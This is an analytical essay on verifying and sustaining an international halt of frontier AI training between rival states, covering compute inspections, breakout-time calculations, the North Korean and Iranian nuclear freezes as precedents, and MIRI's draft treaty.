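The accuser is most likely to believe its own intelligence agencies, so the accused should make their work easier. It could leave satellites a clear view of its cooling equipment and announce in advance when each site will shut down. If the agencies see the heat fade on schedule, they have confirmed part of the halt without relying on the accused's meters. However, Baker and colleagues consider national intelligence harder for third parties to verify, so other governments may not trust the evidence that convinces the accuser.

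Intelligence agencies can also mistake repetition for confirmation. The WMD Commission found that daily reports to the president on one topic seemed to support each other even when they all came from the same source. Nearly everything US intelligence had on Iraq's supposed mobile biological laboratories came from one informant, code-named Curveball, who had made it up. Powell presented the case to the UN without having heard the serious doubts about Curveball. An accuser with three reports that seem to confirm its suspicion should check whether all three came from the same engineer.

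### Who decides what an anomaly means

Many findings will be ambiguous. The example assumes that an innocent state passes the whole inspection 95 percent of the time, which would be hard to achieve. If each of 40 sites has an independent 5 percent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 87 percent. To keep the overall chance at 5 percent, inspectors would need a false-alarm rate of about one in 800 at each site. Both sides should therefore expect anomalies even if the accused is innocent.

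Compute accounting could regularly produce false alarms. Baker and colleagues warn that if inspectors assume chips run very efficiently, to keep a cheater from exploiting a low estimate, an honest operator may be unable to account for all its chip-hours. They suggest estimating the best efficiency operators can achieve in practice and helping the inspected state reach it.

Their paper also lists responses to ambiguous findings, in order of severity:

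- The inspectors ask the accused for an explanation.
- If that isn't enough, they concentrate on the suspect site, staff or activity, for instance by sampling more chips there.
- They ask for more intrusive access, which could go as far as reading the code.
- They demand that the accused switch off some or all of its computers while they investigate.
- The governments enforcing the deal impose part of a penalty, so that a state can't gain from a string of small, deniable violations.

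Switching off the computers is normally an extreme step because it costs so much. Under a monitored halt, the computers at sealed sites are already off, so inspectors can spend a week investigating an odd reading there without worrying that forbidden training is continuing in the same hall. This helps much less if the reading points to an undeclared site.

The list does not specify who decides whether an explanation is good enough. In Iraq, a document from the country's own government suggested that about 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent were "unaccounted for". Blix told the Security Council not to conclude that the chemicals existed, but he could not rule it out. He expected Iraq to produce them or show credible evidence that they were gone. Iraq therefore had to explain the gap, and each government could decide for itself whether Iraq had done so.

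Baker and colleagues cite arms control research that supports a permanent consultative commission, where experts from all parties deal promptly with ambiguities and technical violations. The United States and the Soviet Union created such a commission in 1972 for their missile treaties. The two governments in an AI halt could appoint engineers to a joint panel on the first day and agree on a list of common anomalies, the records that would explain each one, and a deadline for producing them. If power use rose briefly, the records might be a maintenance order and camera footage of the repair, due within 24 hours.

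The accuser could still reject the panel's findings and launch its missiles. But if the accuser's engineers had signed a finding that a pump caused the power reading, leaders who wanted to cite that reading as a reason to attack would have to contradict their own experts. If the engineers disagreed, the panel could publish both explanations and keep the site shut down until someone had tested them.

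## How a temporary halt holds, ends or becomes permanent

A joint panel can keep a site shut while engineers test their explanations, but only while the halt lasts. The accuser will therefore want to know how much warning it would get if the accused broke the halt. That depends on breakout time, the time the accused would need to reach the feared capability after it began cheating or abandoned the halt.

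If the capability is six weeks away, inspectors need two weeks to detect cheating, and the accuser needs three weeks to respond, then the margin is one week (6 − 2 − 3). If the accused breaks the seals openly, detection takes no time and the margin is three weeks. If the margin is negative, the accuser would learn of cheating too late to stop it, so it would have a reason to attack while the halt still holds.

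### How the margin shrinks

The accused can shorten its breakout time by buying more chips and developing better algorithms, even if its sealed chips stay switched off. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, MIRI's draft treaty, cites an estimate that the computing needed to train a model of a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. The table assumes that rate and a chip stock that grows 2.5-fold a year.

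| Length of the halt | Breakout time if only the chips increase | If only the algorithms improve | If both happen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First day | 6 weeks | 6 weeks | 6 weeks |
| 3 months | 4.8 weeks | 4.6 weeks | 3.6 weeks |
| 6 months | 3.8 weeks | 3.5 weeks | 2.2 weeks |
| 1 year | 2.4 weeks | 2.0 weeks | 0.8 weeks |

The accuser needs five weeks to detect cheating and respond. If both trends continue, breakout time falls below that after 33 days.

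This estimate is pessimistic because it treats all six weeks as computing that more chips would speed up, and because a halt would slow the search for better algorithms. If new chips went into sealed storage and algorithms improved only 1.5-fold a year, the margin would last more than five months. But algorithms can also improve in jumps. The draft treaty cites an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of 7.2. A similar discovery during the halt would reduce six weeks to six days.

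Stored weights can remove the safety margin on the first day of a halt. If the accused stopped a six-week training run after two weeks and kept a copy of the unfinished model, it would need only four weeks to finish the run after restarting it. Inspectors can't prove that no copy exists, so the accuser should calculate breakout time from the most advanced model the accused might have.

Added terms could restore the margin. The figures below are assumptions, and each row starts from the original six weeks.

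| Added term | Effect | Margin |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | | 1 week |
| A third country stores the fast cables between racks | Refitting them adds four weeks | 5 weeks |
| Seals send an alarm within a day | Detection takes a day, at known sites only | About 3 weeks |
| The accuser prepares its response in advance | Response takes one week | 3 weeks |
| All of these together | | About 9 weeks |

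The two sides could also lock the stored weights with a digital key that neither can use alone, though this protects only the copies that the accused hands over. The most drastic option is to dismantle the chips and the factories that make them. A country might then need a decade or more to rebuild, according to the draft treaty. MIRI decided against this because people would lose the safe uses of existing AI. It hopes that strong verification and a willingness to enforce the rules will make up for the shorter warning.

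### Whether the leader keeps its lead

If the United States and China seal all their AI chips, the leader keeps its better models and the gap stays roughly the same. If they only limit the size of training runs, the follower can keep training up to the limit, while the leader, already at the limit, has to wait. But if the limit still allows both countries to buy chips, and their stocks grow at the same rate, the United States' lead in number of chips would grow during the halt because it starts with much more compute.

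A leader that stops alone gives up part of its lead. The draft treaty estimates that a US pause might last around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. The plan modeled on the Cuban missile crisis also puts China's models about six months behind, or eight to ten months behind the level of Anthropic's Claude Mythos after accounting for China's slower buildout of chips. Its rough estimate is that China would need 10 to 14 months to reach the point where the United States had stopped, because Chinese developers could no longer learn from newer American models by studying them or training on their answers.

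A three-month halt would use up half of the United States' lead if that lead is six months, but only 21 to 30 percent if it is 10 to 14 months. These estimates are all weak. MIRI's comes from public comparisons of models in 2025, which miss unreleased models, and the longer one is presented as a guess. A spy who copied the leading model's weights could also eliminate the lead in a day.

If China is the accused country, halting alone would put it further behind the United States, so it would probably demand that American laboratories stop too. The United States would then have to stop while it was ahead. MIRI admits that its own proposed agreement would give up the US lead, but considers that better than a race.

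### North Korea, 1994–2002

In the spring of 1994 North Korea unloaded fuel containing enough plutonium for several bombs from its reactor at Yongbyon. The United States considered bombing the site. Former president Jimmy Carter flew to Pyongyang in June and obtained an offer to freeze the program, and in October the two governments signed the Agreed Framework.

North Korea shut down the reactor and the plant that separated plutonium from used fuel, and stopped building two larger reactors. IAEA inspectors stayed at the site, sealed equipment and installed cameras, while technicians packed about 8,000 used fuel rods into canisters. In return, the United States promised to arrange 500,000 tonnes of fuel oil a year and two new reactors less suited to making weapons, with a target date of 2003. North Korea did not have to account fully for the plutonium it had already separated until much of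 the work on the new reactors was done. An AI halt could likewise begin before the two sides settle what the accused side did earlier.

The freeze at Yongbyon held for eight years, and the two larger reactors were never finished. But the IAEA's monitoring didn't cover secret work on enriching uranium, and the promised reactors fell far behind schedule, with the first concrete poured in August 2002. Two months later Washington accused North Korea of having a uranium program, and in November the United States and its partners suspended the oil deliveries. In December North Korea cut the seals, disabled the cameras and ordered the inspectors out, and the last of them left on New Year's Eve.

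The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires three months' notice of withdrawal. North Korea had given notice in 1993 and suspended it one day before it took effect, so in January 2003 it claimed it needed to wait only one more day. By mid-2003 it said it had extracted the plutonium from all 8,000 fuel rods. It tested its first nuclear weapon in October 2006.

The United States was warned immediately, and North Korea took months to extract the plutonium, so judged by breakout time alone, the United States had ample time to act. It didn't stop the extraction, partly because it was preparing to invade Iraq. An AI halt could fail in the same way if the accuser detects a breach in time but has no response it is willing to carry out. The fuel rods had also stayed in North Korea throughout the freeze, much as a model's weights would stay with the accused.

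### Iran, 2013 to the present

In September 2013 Barack Obama telephoned Iran's new president, Hassan Rouhani. It was the first direct contact between presidents of the two countries since Iran's 1979 revolution, according to The Iran Primer's *Iran Nuke Program 4*. American and Iranian negotiators had already been meeting secretly in Oman. On 24 November Iran and six world powers signed a six-month interim deal, which took effect in January 2014.

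Iran stopped enriching uranium above 5 percent, agreed to dilute or convert its stock of uranium enriched to 20 percent, and installed no more centrifuges (the machines that enrich uranium). Inspectors could visit its two enrichment plants daily. Iran received some of its frozen money in installments, so it would lose the next payment if it broke the terms.

The negotiators missed their first deadline in July 2014 and a second in November, and extended the freeze both times. The November extension added commitments, and in February 2015 the IAEA confirmed that Iran was keeping them, according to the Arms Control Association's *Timeline of Nuclear Diplomacy With Iran, 1967-2023*. The full agreement followed in July 2015. The freeze was planned for six months but had lasted two years by the time the agreement took effect in January 2016.

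The 2015 agreement was designed to lengthen Iran's breakout time, the time it would need to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. US officials had estimated this at two to three months, and the agreement extended it to at least a year. Iran shipped 8.5 tonnes of low-enriched uranium to Russia and removed excess centrifuges from its underground plant at Fordow. It exceeded its limit of 130 tonnes of heavy water twice in 2016, each time by less than a tonne, and got back under the limit by sending some abroad. The most important limits on enrichment were to last 10 to 15 years.

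American politics endangered the agreement more than these violations did. In March 2015 Senator Tom Cotton and 46 colleagues warned Iran that the next president could revise any deal "with the stroke of a pen". President Trump withdrew in May 2018, although inspectors were still reporting that Iran was complying. Iran kept to the limits for about a year, then began to exceed them and later restricted inspections. It still had the centrifuges it had stored under the agreement. By 2023 a senior Pentagon official estimated its breakout time at about 12 days.

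Iran and the United States began new talks on 12 April 2025, according to The Iran Primer. On 12 June Iran told the IAEA about an enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors were due there on 13 June, but a bombing campaign began that day and nobody from the agency has ever seen the plant, according to Weiss (2026), *IAEA unable to verify Iran’s uranium stockpile*. Israel started the campaign and the United States joined it. The agency has since had access to none of Iran's key nuclear sites except the Bushehr power plant, according to Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. It can't account for about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, not far below the 90 percent used in bombs.

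The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. In June, after a ceasefire, the United States and Iran signed a memorandum that gave them 60 days to negotiate a final deal, extendable by mutual consent. JNS's *Full text* (2026) gives the memorandum as read out by a senior US official. Iran promised to maintain the "current status quo" of its nuclear program, and the two sides were to set up a monitoring mechanism later. Inspectors had been shut out for a year, so nobody outside Iran could say exactly what the status quo was.

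The two sides soon disagreed about inspections as well. The head of the IAEA said the deal gave his inspectors access, while Iran's deputy foreign minister said there were no plans to admit them (Reuters, *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says*, 2026). The memorandum lasted 26 days. It collapsed after Iran resumed attacks on merchant ships and the United States launched strikes in response, according to gCaptain's *U.S. to Resume Maritime Blockade of Iran on Tuesday*. The United States resumed its blockade of Iranian ports on 14 July.

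The 2026 freeze failed over shipping before anyone had tested its nuclear terms. An AI halt could fail for similar reasons if the two governments tied it to their trade truce, because a quarrel over tariffs could then lead to the chips being restarted. The halt would be safer as a separate agreement.

The stalemate continued into December. *Trump and Tehran gamble on time as Iran war stalemate deepens* (Nakhoul and Irish, 2026) reports that both governments have been acting as if time were on their side, which gives neither a reason to concede. On 1 December Trump said the United States no longer wanted a peace deal "in any form", the Russian magazine *Expert* reported. Qatar said the same day that mediators were still in contact with all parties, according to The Times of Israel's *Qatar touts efforts to revive US-Iran talks despite months-long deadlock* (2026).

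Iran says it can't discuss monitoring while it faces threats of further attacks on its nuclear sites, according to Outlook India's *The Nuclear Blind Spot Growing Inside Iran*. *Trump’s ‘no war, no peace’ strategy on Iran has run its course* (Al-Sharif, 2026) reports that Iran's parliament took up a bill to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty after the IAEA's board voted 23 to 3 in September to refer Iran to the Security Council. An accused state that had followed these events would probably want a written pledge that the accuser won't attack while inspectors are working. The accuser would want the pledge to lapse if the accused state expelled the inspectors.

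### Expiry, renewal and penalties

The simplest way to end a halt is to set an end date in advance. An accused state will accept a halt more readily if it knows when the halt will end, and its companies can plan for that date. But both sides can use the halt to prepare for rapid development afterward. If the accuser expects the accused state to do this when a 90-day halt expires, the accuser has a reason to attack shortly before then.

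Tying renewal to verification milestones makes the end of a halt less abrupt. For example, a 90-day halt could renew automatically unless both sides agree that the suspicion has been resolved, and data halls could reopen as checks on them began to work. By day 30 inspectors might have sealed the largest sites, and by day 90 they might have compared chip inventories with sales records. The agreement would have to say what happens if one side causes a missed milestone. Otherwise an accuser could prolong the halt by sending too few inspectors, and an accused state could refuse visas and then complain that the process had failed.

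Agreed penalties give each side something to lose if it breaks the halt. Under the "snapback" procedure in the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, UN sanctions would return 30 days after a party complained of a serious violation unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. A permanent member therefore couldn't use its veto to stop them returning. Britain, France and Germany used the procedure in 2025. In an AI halt, the penalty could be a ban on chip sales or the loss of money held by a third country.

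The snapback could punish only Iran, but the United States was the first to leave the deal. A penalty in an AI halt should therefore apply to the accuser as well. An accuser that attacked or withdrew without evidence that the panel accepted could, for instance, forfeit a deposit. Money alone would not restrain a government that expected to gain a decisive advantage, but it could matter to one that was merely tired of the agreement.

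Either side should also have to give notice before leaving, and the seals should stay in place until the notice period ends. Eight weeks would give the accuser the three weeks it needs to respond and leave time for talks. A state can argue its way around such a rule, as North Korea did with its one-day notice, so it would help if a third country held the cables until the eight weeks were over.

### MIRI's long halt

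MIRI's agreement has no planned end date. The United States and China would lead a coalition and try to bring in nearly every other country, because a halt by those two alone might last only a couple of years before someone else caught up. Both countries would sit on an executive council that acts by consensus, so either could block a decision to loosen the rules.

The agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitor those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Anyone with more than 16 H100-equivalents in one place (about $500,000 worth in 2025) would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Existing models could stay in use. Members would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer, and medium-sized training runs could use only methods on an approved list. The coalition would respond to violations first with diplomacy and sanctions, and could then disrupt the offending project.

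The halt would end when AI development was no longer catastrophically dangerous. Possible conditions for ending it include a years-long record of solving problems in alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), broad agreement that the methods would work on superintelligence, and a cautious development project under global monitoring. Meeting them could take decades. MIRI thinks a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might also be too short.

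Some researchers think a much shorter pause would be enough because AI could do the alignment research itself. MIRI replies that early systems may not solve problems this hard quickly, and that people may not be able to trust their work. This is a serious objection to relying on automated research, but it doesn't show that alignment would take decades. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, calls the research ban one of the weaker parts of the plan because it is hard to verify. MIRI also designed the agreement for a world that stops before AI can substantially automate its own development. In this crisis the accuser fears that the accused already has a model that can do this, so the rules would have to restrict inference as well.

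### Is a short halt worth having?

There is a strong case for treating a short halt only as a step toward a fuller agreement. When the halt ends, the commitment problem returns, because the accused still can't credibly promise not to use its growing strength. It may also have more chips and better algorithms by then, so the accuser would face the same decision with less warning. The 2013 interim deal with Iran succeeded because it led to a fuller one, but no such deal followed the 2026 memorandum, and both sides were fighting again within a month.

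But the alarm may be false. In the crisis described at the start, inspectors could check all the warning signs within weeks. They might find, for example, that the burst of fast research came from a single lucky project. If a shutdown costs $1 billion a week, three weeks would cost $3 billion, very little compared with a war.

A false alarm also leaves more time. If the accused turns out to be a year, rather than six weeks, from the feared capability, the margin lasts about 14 months, even if chips and algorithms improve at the rates in the first table. The accuser could call off its attack without a permanent treaty, though it would have good reason to negotiate one during those months.

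The two governments won't know at the start which case they are in, so the first agreement should provide for both. If the inspectors can explain the warning signs and find no advanced model, the halls reopen in stages. Otherwise, the halt continues, new chips go into storage, and negotiations on a longer agreement begin at once. On the six-week assumption, the negotiators would have about a month before the margin disappeared, while the public talks that produced Iran's interim deal took almost two months.
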